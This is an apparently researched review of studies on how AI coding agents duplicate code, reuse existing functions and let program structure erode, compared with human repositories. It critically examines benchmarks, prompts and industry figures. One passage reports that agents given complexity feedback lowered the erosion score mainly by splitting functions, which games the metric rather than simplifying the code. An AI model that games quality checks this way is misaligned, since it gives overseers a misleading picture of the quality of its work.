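The choice of one repository also matters because agents differ. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, they differed more from one another than from people. Huang and colleagues do not break the crewAI result down by agent. The human pull requests may also include AI-assisted work, because *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced AIDev, counts a pull request as human if no autonomous agent created it. This would probably make the gap between agents and people look smaller than it is.

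The crewAI result is a good reason to suspect that agents reuse less code than people, but the 1.87 figure doesn't show that they duplicate nearly twice as much.

### How reviewers reacted

Huang and colleagues also looked at whether reviewers objected. They used a language model to sort the comments people left on the full set of pull requests into six emotions and a neutral category. Most comments were neutral, whether an agent or a human had written the pull request. Agents' pull requests drew more comments classed as neutral, joy or sadness, while humans' drew more classed as anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents' code looks plausible, so reviewers check whether it works and overlook duplication.

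The results don't test this explanation, because the researchers did not compare reactions to more and less redundant pull requests. They had redundancy scores only for crewAI, while the comments came from all the repositories. A reviewer might notice a duplicate and politely ask the agent to remove it, or might see no point in being angry with a program. The emotion model was also trained on general English, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may misclassify technical discussion. Counting how often reviewers point out that a function already exists would be more informative.

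### Chains of tasks in one repository

It is often unclear whether an ordinary pull request could have reused suitable existing code. Ma and colleagues designed a benchmark, RepoReuse, in which every task has a known solution that reuses existing code. It contains 75 chains of five tasks, or *turns*, set in five established Python libraries. In each turn, an agent must write a new file with three functions.

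OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the calls within a library to find related internal functions, then wrote a task that needed them, a reference solution that called them and a set of tests. The task descriptions never name the library functions. From the second turn on, the reference solution calls an average of 1.9 functions from the original library and 2.4 from earlier turns. The agent's own code stays in the project between turns, whether or not it works. Each turn starts a new session, and the agent receives a list giving the name, parameters and behaviour of each function it wrote earlier, but not the code.

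Ma and colleagues call the existing functions used by the reference solution *targets*. They measure:

- *reuse*, the share of targets that the agent's new code calls;
- *recall*, the share of targets of which the agent read at least one line during that turn;
- *duplicated chains*, the share of chains in which the agent has reimplemented at least one target so far, by the 80% rule.

They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash, Qwen3.7-plus and GLM-5.3. Each model ran in two *harnesses*, the programs that let a model read files and run commands. One was mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and the other was OpenCode, which has separate tools for searching, reading and editing. The eight combinations produced 3,000 turns. These are the averages:

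| | First turn | Last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own earlier functions reused | 83.9% (turn 2) | 69.1% |
| Duplicated chains | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents read far less of the library in later turns but still called almost as many of the library functions they needed. By the last turn, they were calling at least a quarter of these functions without having read them in that turn. Ma and colleagues think the agents picked up these calls from their own earlier code, which showed how to use the functions.

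Agents also kept adding duplicates at roughly the same rate, even though the share of duplicated chains rose. A chain stays in this category after a single reimplementation, so the share can't fall. If 13.8% of the chains gained their first reimplementation in turn 1 and the risk stayed the same in every later turn, the share after five turns would be 1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵, or about 52%, which is very close to the observed 50.8%. The results therefore don't show that agents became more likely to duplicate code as the project grew, although the amount of duplicated code still increases.

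Duplication differed widely between models. With DeepSeek-v4.1-flash in OpenCode, 25.3% of the chains were duplicated by the end, compared with 69.3% for Qwen3.7-plus in the same harness. DeepSeek-v4.1-flash also reused the most code and passed the most tests.

### Failing to find code and failing to use it

An agent may fail to reuse an existing function because it never found it, or because it found it and wrote its own version anyway. Better search would help only in the first case. Ma and colleagues separate the two cases by checking whether the agent had read the existing function that it did not call.

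Agents failed to reuse library functions partly because they did not find them. The combinations that read the fewest lines of code per turn generally had the lowest recall, and agents were more likely to reuse targets they had read. *RepoNav* (2026) found a similar problem in seven models, which often reached the right file but not the right function. Grouping search results by file helped, but showing the models more of each file's structure was not enough on its own.

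Agents sometimes failed to reuse their own earlier functions even after reading them. Every combination read at least 98.9% of these targets, but reuse ranged from 67.0% to 86.4%. In one chain based on the charting library seaborn, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash had written `center_within_groups`, which subtracts each group's average from its values. The next task was to summarise centred values by category. The agent read its earlier function, then wrote the same logic again in a 262-line file that passed all ten tests. The reference solution called the earlier function and was 68 lines long.

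Rewriting a function can sometimes be sensible. `center_within_groups` had to return its table as plain tuples of rows and column names, which the new code would have had to unpack first. A programmer might reasonably prefer to work on the original table, though probably not if that took nearly 200 extra lines. An earlier function might also be faulty, and calling it would carry its bug into the new code. Agents passed all the tests in only 28% to 72% of turns, depending on the combination. Ma and colleagues do not report reuse separately for earlier functions that worked, so it is unclear how much of the missed reuse was a mistake.

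Finding existing functions and getting a model to use them are separate problems that need different remedies. *TICoder* (2026) tries to address both by searching the repository for functions the new code could call and supplying examples of existing code that calls them. Researchers can measure use on its own by giving a model the relevant functions from the start. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) does this with its Dependency Invocation Rate, the share of the supplied functions, classes and variables that the model's code uses.

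### What counts as a missed opportunity

RepoReuse measures reuse against reference solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its instructions were to write tasks whose solutions depended on the chosen functions, so the reference solutions probably reuse more code than an ordinary programmer's would. An agent that found another good solution using different library functions would get a lower reuse score.

Some of the rules also make reuse harder than it is in real projects. Agents were not allowed to change existing files. A maintainer can add a parameter to a function that does almost the right thing, but an agent had to call it as it was or write something new. To stop agents from finding shortcuts, Ma and colleagues also deleted the libraries' tests and change history, which people often use to learn what a function is for.

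The main limitation is that no human developers did the tasks. The agents missed between 24% and 51% of the library targets, but people might have missed just as many in an unfamiliar library, especially if they had to start each turn with no memory of the last. RepoReuse shows that these agents often rewrite code they could have called, but not that they do so more than people. The main evidence for that comparison is still the crewAI study. Having programmers do a sample of the chains under the same rules could fill the gap.

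### Reminding agents what they have written

An agent with no memory of earlier sessions might reuse more code if it had notes on its previous work. Ma and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode. They ran all 75 chains three times, once with no notes, once with the usual list of interfaces and once with the full source code the agent had written in earlier turns. The project contained the earlier files in every run.

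| Notes | Own functions reused | Library targets read | Duplicated chains by turn 5 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 55.5% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 35.1% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 38.5% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

The list more than doubled reuse of the agent's own functions, while the full source code made no difference. Ma and colleagues conclude that agents need a short map of what exists more than extra information. But only the list came with a sentence encouraging the agent to reuse the functions, although all three versions of the task included a general instruction to reuse existing modules where it made sense.

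The two notes also introduced the earlier work differently. The list began by stating that the repository already contained these modules. The source-code note described the files as submissions from earlier rounds and gave their paths, but did not state outright that they were still there to import, so an agent might have treated them as examples to adapt. Ma and colleagues could separate these effects by adding the list's introduction and encouragement to the source code, and by testing the list without either.

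Some independent evidence supports the idea that long notes work badly. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested four memory systems, which store records of an agent's past work and retrieve them for new tasks. In 11 of 12 pairings of a model with a memory system, the agent solved no more tasks than it did without memory. The researchers traced the problem mainly to the volume of transcript in the retrieved records.

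With the list, however, the agent opened about half as many files as it did without notes, and its reuse of library functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%. Total reuse was still higher. In a typical turn, with 1.9 library functions and 2.4 of its own to reuse, the agent would call about 2.6 of the 4.3 with the list and 1.8 without it. A list that also covered the library might prevent the drop in library reuse, though it would be long for a large project.

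Without the list, duplication did speed up. For the agent with no notes, 22.7% of chains contained duplication after the first turn. At a constant risk per turn, that would have reached 72% by the fifth turn, but it reached 89.3%. This is probably because, from the second turn on, the agent could duplicate its own functions as well as the library's. The list hardly changed the share of tests passed, so a team that judged its agents by tests alone would see no benefit from it.

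Notes can also help an agent find the file responsible for a bug. In *Stratum* (2026), a fresh agent investigated eight real bugs using notes that a different model had left in an earlier session. It identified the correct file in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for an agent that could only search the repository.

But old notes can mislead an agent. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on the histories of real Python projects. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, the A-Mem system raised the share solved from 35.3% to 40.4% when the history contained only related work. However, the memory systems also made the agent fail some tasks that it could solve without them, mainly because it applied what it had stored without checking that it suited the new task. A list of interfaces carries a similar risk if nobody updates it when the functions change.

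## How programs written by agents change as they are extended

Unlike RepoReuse, which placed agents in libraries that people had written, SlopCodeBench starts them with an empty folder, so any copied or tangled code in the result is the agent's own. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight *checkpoints*, stages that each add to the specification the agent's program must meet. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, all writing Python.

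One problem asks for a command-line tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool must find text in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, and the third adds patterns that match the structure of the code instead of its exact text. An agent that put all its matching logic into one function at the start must either reorganise that function or add another branch to it.

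The specification defines only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent decides how to divide the code into files and functions. The agent sees some examples but never the tests. Its session data is wiped between checkpoints, so it must reread its program at each one.

No model solved a whole problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints when a checkpoint counted only if the program had also passed all the earlier ones. It passed the core tests at 66.8% of checkpoints. The measurements below therefore come mostly from programs that handle the main cases but get some of the others wrong.

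### Verbosity and structural erosion

Orlanski and colleagues scored the code at every checkpoint in two ways. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that look wasteful:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or belong to a clone) / (all lines of code)

A line that pattern rules flag and that also belongs to a clone counts once. If pattern rules flag 30 lines of a 100-line program and 12 lines belong to clones, with 5 lines in both groups, the verbosity is (30 + 12 − 5) / 100 = 0.37.

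One rule flags loops over `range(len(...))`, so it would flag the loop header in the earlier `sum_prices` example. That line is clumsy, but the function needs some kind of loop. Verbosity therefore counts both duplicated code and code that is merely longer or more awkward than necessary. It also misses rewritten functions, at least in *scb-check*, the tool for scoring other projects in the same way, because that tool finds clones by matching syntax trees.

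*Structural erosion* measures how far a program's complexity is concentrated in its most complex functions. Each function has a *mass*, its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines:

mass(f) = complexity(f) × √lines(f)

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
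|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 64 | 12 × 8 = 96 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |

Only A is above 10, so the erosion is 96/121, or 0.79. Suppose a programmer splits A, which has 11 decision points, into two 32-line functions, one with six decision points and the other with five. Their complexities are 7 and 6, so no function is above 10 and the erosion falls to zero. The program still makes the same 11 decisions in about the same number of lines. If each half does a recognisable job, the code is probably easier to read. If the cut is arbitrary, a reader has to jump between two functions to follow one piece of logic, but the erosion is still zero.

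### Longer functions and more copies

Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' *trajectories* (a trajectory is one agent's progress through one problem) and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average complexity of the most complex function rose from 27.5 to 69.

In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a `main` function that grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first, the function used Python's standard library to read the command-line options. By the end, the agent had replaced this with a loop of its own, which handled every option in two forms. Here is a simplified version for two of the seven options:

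```python
if arg == "--role":
    role = args[n + 1]
    n += 2
elif arg.startswith("--role="):
    role = arg[7:]
    n += 1
elif arg == "--scope":
    scope = args[n + 1]
    n += 2
elif arg.startswith("--scope="):
    scope = arg[8:]
    n += 1
```

Each new option adds two more branches with the same structure. The agent never wrote a small helper function that could read all the options. Adding one would reduce both duplication and complexity, because the repeated branches cause both.

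Orlanski's *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers* describes another case, from an earlier, 20-problem version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a program that simulates digital circuits, which grew from 627 lines to 5,204. At the third checkpoint, the agent wrote a 65-line function to read numbers. The fourth checkpoint introduced a third logic value, X, and the agent added a 75-line near-copy of the function that accepted X. It changed neither function in the remaining checkpoints. It also made a near-copy of the 150-line class that evaluates a circuit. Kapser and Godfrey's best defence of cloning, that a merged version may be hard to test on old machines, does not apply to a function that turns text into numbers.

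Copying also explains most of the rise in verbosity. Over the course of a problem, duplication grew by 96%, while the density of lines that broke the pattern rules grew by only 0.3%. The agents copied more code as the programs grew, but their line-by-line style hardly changed.

Erosion had almost no correlation with an agent's pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02), while the number of lines had a correlation of −0.21. Erosion was weakly correlated with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17), and the number of lines was more strongly correlated with it (0.50).

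### The 473 human repositories

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues scored 473 Python repositories, including web frameworks, scientific libraries and command-line tools. They chose similar numbers of repositories from four bands of GitHub stars and sampled up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each repository's history. The table compares average scores across the latest versions of the repositories with averages across all of the agents' checkpoints.

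| | Number | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 stars | 114 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 100 to 1,000 stars | 124 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 stars | 120 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 stars or more | 115 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| All repositories | 473 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents' programs | 2,869 checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The agents' averages are 2.3 and 2.0 times the human ones. Hobby projects and major ones score almost the same, so a different mix of popular and obscure projects would not have changed the result much. Only 18 of the repositories are more verbose than the average agent program. One is Hugging Face's transformers library, which scores 0.45. It keeps a separate implementation for each model family, so it repeats a lot of code between files.

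The models vary widely. GPT 5.5 scored 0.32 for verbosity and 0.49 for erosion, while Kimi K2.6 scored 0.51 and 0.76. On both measures, GPT 5.5's score was closer to the human average than to Kimi K2.6's score.

The agents' programs also got worse faster. Their verbosity rose by 0.0144 per checkpoint and their erosion by 0.0264, compared with 0.0022 and 0.0053 per sampled commit in the median human repository. Human repositories usually became more verbose too. Of those with enough data, 68% had higher verbosity in the last sample than in the first. Erosion rose in 53% of them, about what we would expect if there were no trend.

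To check how much machine-generated code in recent commits affects the human scores, Orlanski and colleagues compared each project's median score before and after January 2024, using the 321 repositories with at least three sampled commits on each side of that date. Scores typically rose by 0.002 for verbosity and 0.014 for erosion. They consider this consistent with a small effect of AI assistance. But the median repository's erosion ordinarily grows by more than 0.014 over three steps, so ageing alone could have produced that increase. Either way, the shift is tiny compared with the gap between agents and people.

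### Is the comparison fair?

The sevenfold and fivefold differences in speed have no clear meaning because they compare checkpoints with steps between commits, which are very different units. Each checkpoint adds a whole feature. A step may change only one line, but it can also cover hundreds of commits in an old project, because the researchers sampled only about 30 from each history.

Both scores are also shares of the whole program, so the same new code changes them much more in a small program. If an agent adds 350 lines with a verbosity of 0.50 to a 1,000-line program that scores 0.20, the program's score rises to 0.28. Adding the same lines to a 100,000-line program with the same starting score raises it only to 0.201.

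Work on existing projects shows this dilution. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), four models updated published Python projects to their next release. The starting code had an average erosion of 0.33, very close to that of the 473 repositories. When the agents received only a general reminder about code quality, erosion changed by less than 0.001. Because the original code still made up most of each project, this doesn't show that the new code was good. A fairer comparison of agents and people would plot erosion against growth in program size rather than against checkpoints and commits.

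The young age of the agents' programs is a poor explanation on its own for their high verbosity, since most of the human projects were less verbose at their first sample than at their last. Small size could matter more for erosion, because one long `main` can hold most of the mass in a program with a dozen functions but very little in a program with thousands. The benchmark's problems also include many command-line tools and servers with long lists of options and error conditions, which require many branches.

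The verbosity rules may be biased in favour of human code. Snorkel AI helped to fund the benchmark, and its results page, *SlopCode Bench*, lists 205 rules for "slop", a common name for the bloat and defensive code that people complain about in agents' work. Rules aimed at those faults will probably catch more of the agents' bad habits than of the human ones. The page also shows that cloned lines averaged about 10% in the original study's runs with the ordinary prompt. The agents' total verbosity was 0.44, so at least 0.34 came from lines that only the rules had flagged. The human figure for such lines can't exceed the human total of 0.19. At least 0.15 of the 0.25 gap therefore comes from the rules rather than from clones, so a bias in the rules could affect much of the result. Erosion avoids this problem because it uses only complexity and length.

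A better test would give agents and people the same tasks in the same projects. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) have registered a plan for such a test in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. They will ask agents to fix problems that developers fixed before 2021 in mature open-source projects, starting from the code as it was before each fix. They then intend to compare complexity, duplication and other measures across releases. Because each agent will start from the human version of the project, the design will be better suited to measuring single changes than to showing what happens when agents build on their own work.

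### Asking for cleaner code

The agents had little reason to tidy up old code, because the standard prompt asked for a program that fully met the specification and added that this was all they needed to do. A developer given the same instruction might also leave old code alone.

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts. In one, called anti-slop, they told the agent to avoid very large functions, unnecessary checks, trivial wrappers and similar faults. The table shows how the results changed when this prompt replaced the standard one.

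| | Verbosity | Erosion | Checkpoints passed (strict) | Core tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 0.46 → 0.31 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 11.2% → 11.2% | 60.7% → 57.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 62.8% → 61.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 66.8% → 63.3% |

With this prompt, GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 had less erosion than the average human repository, and GPT 5.5 almost matched it on verbosity. Much of the gap between agents and people therefore depends on what the agents are asked to do. The verbosity scores may somewhat overstate the improvement, because the prompt names several of the faults that the rules detect.

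The cleaner code was slightly less correct. GPT 5.5's strict score fell by 5.6 points, or 11 of 196 checkpoints. Under strict scoring, a failed checkpoint also fails all the later ones, so a few early mistakes could have caused the drop. Scores on the core tests, which are less sensitive to this, also fell by between 1.6 and 3.6 points for all three models.

The anti-slop prompt reduced the programs' initial erosion but had little effect on how fast they declined. Only GPT 5.4's code improved from start to finish. One reason for the decline may be that, from the second checkpoint on, the prompt told agents to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages refactoring. The second alternative, plan-first, told agents to plan before coding and to refactor at the end of each checkpoint. It reduced erosion less than the anti-slop prompt did, to between 0.29 and 0.55, and the programs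 still declined, so a general request to refactor is evidently not enough to prevent this.

### Reporting complexity during the work

Agents responded much more strongly when they received a list of the functions that were too complex. Chapados and colleagues ran four newer models on 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems. After every turn in which an agent changed code, their tool sent the agent a list of the changed functions with a complexity above 6 and a request to simplify them. In comparison runs, agents received equally frequent reminders without measurements.

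With reminders alone, final erosion ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the complexity reports, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models, so its steady rise is avoidable. The reports added little for Haiku, because reminders alone had already cut its erosion by 0.38.

But an agent can get the score to zero by splitting functions alone, as in the worked example. To test for this, Chapados and colleagues merged functions that were called only once back into the code that called them, in the runs with and without reports. For the three models other than Haiku, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion between the two sets of runs remained. Splitting thus seems to explain most of the improvement, although some of the merged functions may have been ones a good programmer would keep. The reports also had some effect beyond splitting,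 since the total amount of branching in these models' programs fell by 14% to 21% and verbosity improved.

The effect of this feedback on correctness is uncertain. Agents that received reports on both complexity and untested lines passed an average of 1.7 percentage points fewer of the hidden tests, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to +0.1, but a second analysis of the same runs found a small loss. Reports on untested lines alone worsened erosion by about 0.06 on average, so feedback on one aspect of quality can harm another.

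### Newer models

Snorkel AI's page has scores for models released since the original study. These are some of them, with GPT 5.5 for comparison:

| | Reasoning effort | Verbosity | Erosion | Cloned lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | high | 0.32 | 0.49 | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 0.35 | 0.70 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | extra high | 0.24 | 0.50 | 2.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | extra high | 0.24 | 0.47 | 3.3% |
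| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 0.23 | 0.70 | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | extra high | 0.16 | 0.56 | 1.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | medium | 0.39 | 0.79 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | extra high | 0.36 | 0.75 | 20.3% |

At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra writes less verbose code than the average human repository contains. Erosion has improved much less than verbosity, and every run in the table scores well above the human 0.34. Opus 5.5 and Astra wrote much cleaner code when allowed to reason for longer. Longer reasoning made little difference to GPT-6 Sol's two main scores, but Sol's share of cloned lines rose eightfold. Astra also has the best strict pass rate, at 16.3%, so low verbosity and correctness can go together.

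The leaderboard does not list the prompt used for each run. Its three entries for GPT 5.4 match the three prompts in the original study, which shows that it mixes prompts, so some of the differences between newer models could come from their instructions. The verbosity score has also changed between versions. An earlier copy of the page by Snorkel AI gave Claude Opus 4.5 a verbosity of 0.30, while the later copy and the paper give 0.43, though the model's erosion score barely changed. A team's score for its own project is therefore comparable only with figures from the same version of the rules.

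### Patch length on long tasks

SlopCodeBench has no human solutions to its problems, so it can't show how much code a person would have needed. *LoopsBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison of code length. Its 112 tasks come from university programming projects, sequences of real pull requests and the code behind series of research papers. Each task is divided into smaller units that build on one another, each with its own tests and a reference patch from the original project.

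For the units that an agent eventually solved, they divided the length of its patch by the length of the reference. The ratio depended on the harness:

| Harness | Patch length relative to the reference |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.58 |
| Codex | 1.71 |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.83 |
| OpenHands | 2.31 |
| SWE-agent | 2.36 |
| mini-swe-agent | 2.54 |

Older models wrote single functions about half as long as the human ones, whereas these agents wrote patches at least one and a half times as long as the human patches. Missing behaviour is unlikely to explain the difference in patch length, because both patches pass the same tests for the unit. The ratios do not measure how much of the extra code is redundant, since an agent may also have added checks that the original left out. The harnesses are hard to rank because they solved different sets of units. Even the best combination of model and harness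 fully completed only 25% of the tasks, so the comparison leaves out much of the harder work.

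## Duplication in projects that adopted AI tools

Unlike benchmark results, data from working projects cover the code that people keep after editing and review and then maintain. However, it can be unclear how much of that code an AI tool wrote. If an agent writes 40 lines and a programmer renames two variables, deletes ten lines and commits the rest, the project's history normally names the programmer as the author of all 30.

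Researchers who don't know whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of code have to infer it. They can compare code from before and after a project adopted an AI tool, track code across many companies as AI use grows, or look for comments in which programmers say they used AI. Each method has produced a different result on duplication.

### Finding the projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers can give Cursor standing instructions in a `.cursorrules` file or a `.cursor` folder. If they commit these to a public repository, the date of the first such commit shows roughly when the project adopted Cursor.

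He and colleagues searched GitHub and found Cursor files in 3,306 repositories. They kept the 806 that had at least ten stars and were still available, most of which had adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. Few were mature codebases. The median project was about 17 months old and had three contributors and 51 stars.

They then looked for similar projects that had not visibly adopted Cursor. They estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month from its age and recent activity, such as pull requests, issues and new stars. They matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had a similar probability and the same main programming language. Many adopters shared a match, so this produced 1,380 different controls. The main analysis used 801 adopters and 1,172 controls.

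### Difference-in-differences

Suppose 12% of a project's lines are duplicated before it adopts Cursor and 15% afterwards. Over the same months, a similar project without Cursor goes from 8% to 10%. Duplication rose by 3 percentage points in the first project and 2 in the second, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 1 percentage point. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, accounts for the first project's higher starting level and for anything that raised duplication equally in both projects.

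He and colleagues applied the same idea to hundreds of projects with different adoption dates:

1. They took every month in which a project had not adopted Cursor, including the early months of projects that adopted it later.
2. From these months, they estimated each project's usual level, the shift common to all projects in each calendar month, and the influence of factors such as the project's size and age.
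3. They used these estimates to predict what each adopter would have looked like in each later month without Cursor.
4. They subtracted the prediction from the actual value and averaged the differences.

If Y is the actual value for project i in month t, the prediction and the effect are:

Ŷ(i, t) = μ(i) + λ(t) + Γ × Z(i, t)

effect = average of [Y(i, t) − Ŷ(i, t)] over all months after adoption

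Here μ is the project's usual level, λ is the shift shared by all projects in a given month, Z is the set of other factors, and Γ is their weights. The outcomes are logarithms, so an effect of 0.348 means an increase of e^0.348 − 1, or about 42%.

The method works only if adopters and controls would have changed in parallel without Cursor. Nobody can observe this directly, but the assumption would be doubtful if the two groups were already diverging before adoption. He and colleagues found no significant sign of divergence between six and two months before adoption. However, their test can't detect other changes that happened at the same time as adoption. For example, if a team installed Cursor to help build an ambitious new feature, the estimated effect of Cursor would include the effect of starting that feature.

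### More complexity, but no clear rise in duplication

In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines as expected, and commits were up by 55%. Both gains had disappeared after two months. Complexity and static analysis warnings also rose, and were still elevated at the end of the six months that He and colleagues plotted.

They checked these results by calculating the effect in two other ways. The table gives the average change after adoption under each method, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

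| | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +28.6% | +82.7% | +53.6% |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | +18.5% | −10.5% (n.s.) |
| Complexity | +41.6% | +26.0% | −3.8% (n.s.) |
| Share of lines duplicated | +7.0% (n.s.) | +1.6% (n.s.) | −0.3% (n.s.) |

None of the methods shows a clear effect on duplication. The estimated 7.0% increase is relative, so a project with 10% of its lines duplicated would go to 10.7%. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval of about −2% to +17%, so a modest increase is possible but a very large one is unlikely in these projects.

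Duplication here is measured as a share of the code, whereas complexity and warnings are totals for the whole project. If a project doubles in size and 10% of its lines are still duplicated, measured duplication doesn't change, even though there are twice as many duplicated lines to maintain. Since adopters wrote more code, they probably ended up with more duplicated lines.

SonarQube, the tool that measured duplication, also leaves out short copies. It usually counts code as duplicated only when at least ten statements in a row or 100 tokens match, so it would normally leave out a copied six-line helper.

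The estimated 42% increase in complexity is uncertain. He and colleagues used SonarQube's *cognitive complexity*, which is similar to cyclomatic complexity but penalises nested branches more heavily. The main method puts the increase between 27% and 57%, by the same calculation as for duplication. The Callaway and Sant'Anna method, which estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters before averaging, gives a range from −23% to +20%. These ranges don't overlap, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the only reason for the disagreement. The methods also adjust differently for size and other changing factors, so He and colleagues advise caution about all their quality results.

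A further model estimates how size, complexity and output affect one another from month to month. In this model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings after accounting for the size of the codebase, so much of the increase in warnings may come from having more code. Cursor still raised complexity by about 9% compared with similar projects. Because the model holds the previous month's complexity fixed, the 9% is an immediate effect that could build up over time.

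In a sample of warnings from the adopters, those about unneeded code, such as unused variables, unused imports and commented-out code, rose from 6.6 to 22.7 per project per month. This before-and-after comparison has no controls, and SonarQube may have deleted some older warnings that developers had since fixed, which would make the first figure too low.

### What the Cursor estimate leaves out

A configuration file shows that somebody set up Cursor, but not that the whole team used it or kept using it. He et al. suspect that many developers tried it with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped. If so, the average includes many months in which Cursor wrote little or nothing, and steady use could have a larger effect. In projects where the people who had edited the Cursor configuration files made at least 80% of the commits, there were signs of a modest increase in duplication.

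Developers in the control projects could also have used GitHub Copilot or pasted in answers from ChatGPT without leaving a trace, so the comparison is not between AI and no AI. Among the adopters, 382 had files suggesting they might use another AI tool, and the effects were somewhat weaker in this group. If every AI tool increases duplication by about the same amount, comparing Cursor users with Copilot users would show no difference.

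### GitClear's figures for the whole industry

The most widely quoted figures on rising duplication come from GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work. Its 2026 report, written with GitKraken, another developer tools company, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication rose by 81% compared with the time before AI, and moved lines fell by 70%. A duplicate here is a repeated run of at least five meaningful lines.

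Both companies have a commercial interest in persuading managers that code quality needs monitoring. The numbers may still be right, but outsiders can't check them against the private code of GitClear's customers.

GitClear (2024) defines a *moved* line as one that a developer cuts and pastes into a new file, or into a new function in the same file, and treats such lines as a sign of refactoring for reuse. Suppose a programmer writing reports needs a 12-line date parser from the invoicing code. Moving the parser into a shared file and calling it from both places counts as 12 moved lines, while pasting a second copy into the reporting code counts as 12 duplicated lines.

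Counting moved lines measures reuse only roughly. Calling a helper function already in a shared file moves no lines, while splitting a long file in two can move hundreds without any new reuse. The measurement therefore doesn't fully support LeadDev's summary that reuse is "down 70%". A separate measure of how often new commits add calls to other functions is closer to the usual meaning of reuse, and it fell by 35%.

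In its earlier work, GitClear gave moved lines as a percentage of all changes. GitClear's *AI Research Background* reports that they fell from 25% in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025, while copied and pasted lines rose from 8% to 18%. The share of moved lines falls when developers add more new code, even if they move as much as before. If the number of moved lines stayed constant and the total volume of changes grew to two and a half times its original size, the share would fall from 25% to 10%. Growth in volume can't explain the rise in copied lines, because it would have lowered their share too.

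The reported increase in duplication varies widely between GitClear's publications. *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) advertises "4x more code cloning". An earlier LeadDev article on the same research, which covered 211 million changed lines, reports an eightfold rise during 2024 in blocks of five or more lines that duplicate neighbouring code. The reports probably counted different things or used different samples, so their figures don't form a single trend. If they had measured the same thing, duplication would have had to fall sharply after 2024 for the 2026 measurement to show an increase of only 81%. GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that duplication had recently grown more slowly.

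### What else changed

GitClear's trends show that duplication rose while AI use was growing. To measure that use, the company at first relied on surveys of developers, as slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) explain. But a good deal else was different by 2026:

- Many technology companies had cut jobs from late 2022 onwards, which may have left fewer people with time to tidy old code.
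- GitClear's data came largely from private repositories, and the mix may have shifted as customers joined and left. New projects naturally contain less old code to refactor.
- Developers were producing more. GitClear puts the increase in the median developer's output between 2022 and 2025 at 9%.
- The AI tools themselves had changed from suggesting the next few lines to editing whole projects, so even a real effect of AI would be an average over very different products.

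The baseline is also unclear. The 2026 data begin in 2023, but in its first report GitClear had looked for AI's effects in 2023 by comparing that year with earlier ones.

In the 2026 report, AI-assisted commits made up a quarter of the total. If all commits are the same size and the other three quarters duplicated no more than before, the AI-assisted ones would need about 4.2 times the old rate of duplication to raise the average by 81%. That rate is high but possible, so AI-assisted commits could directly account for the whole increase.

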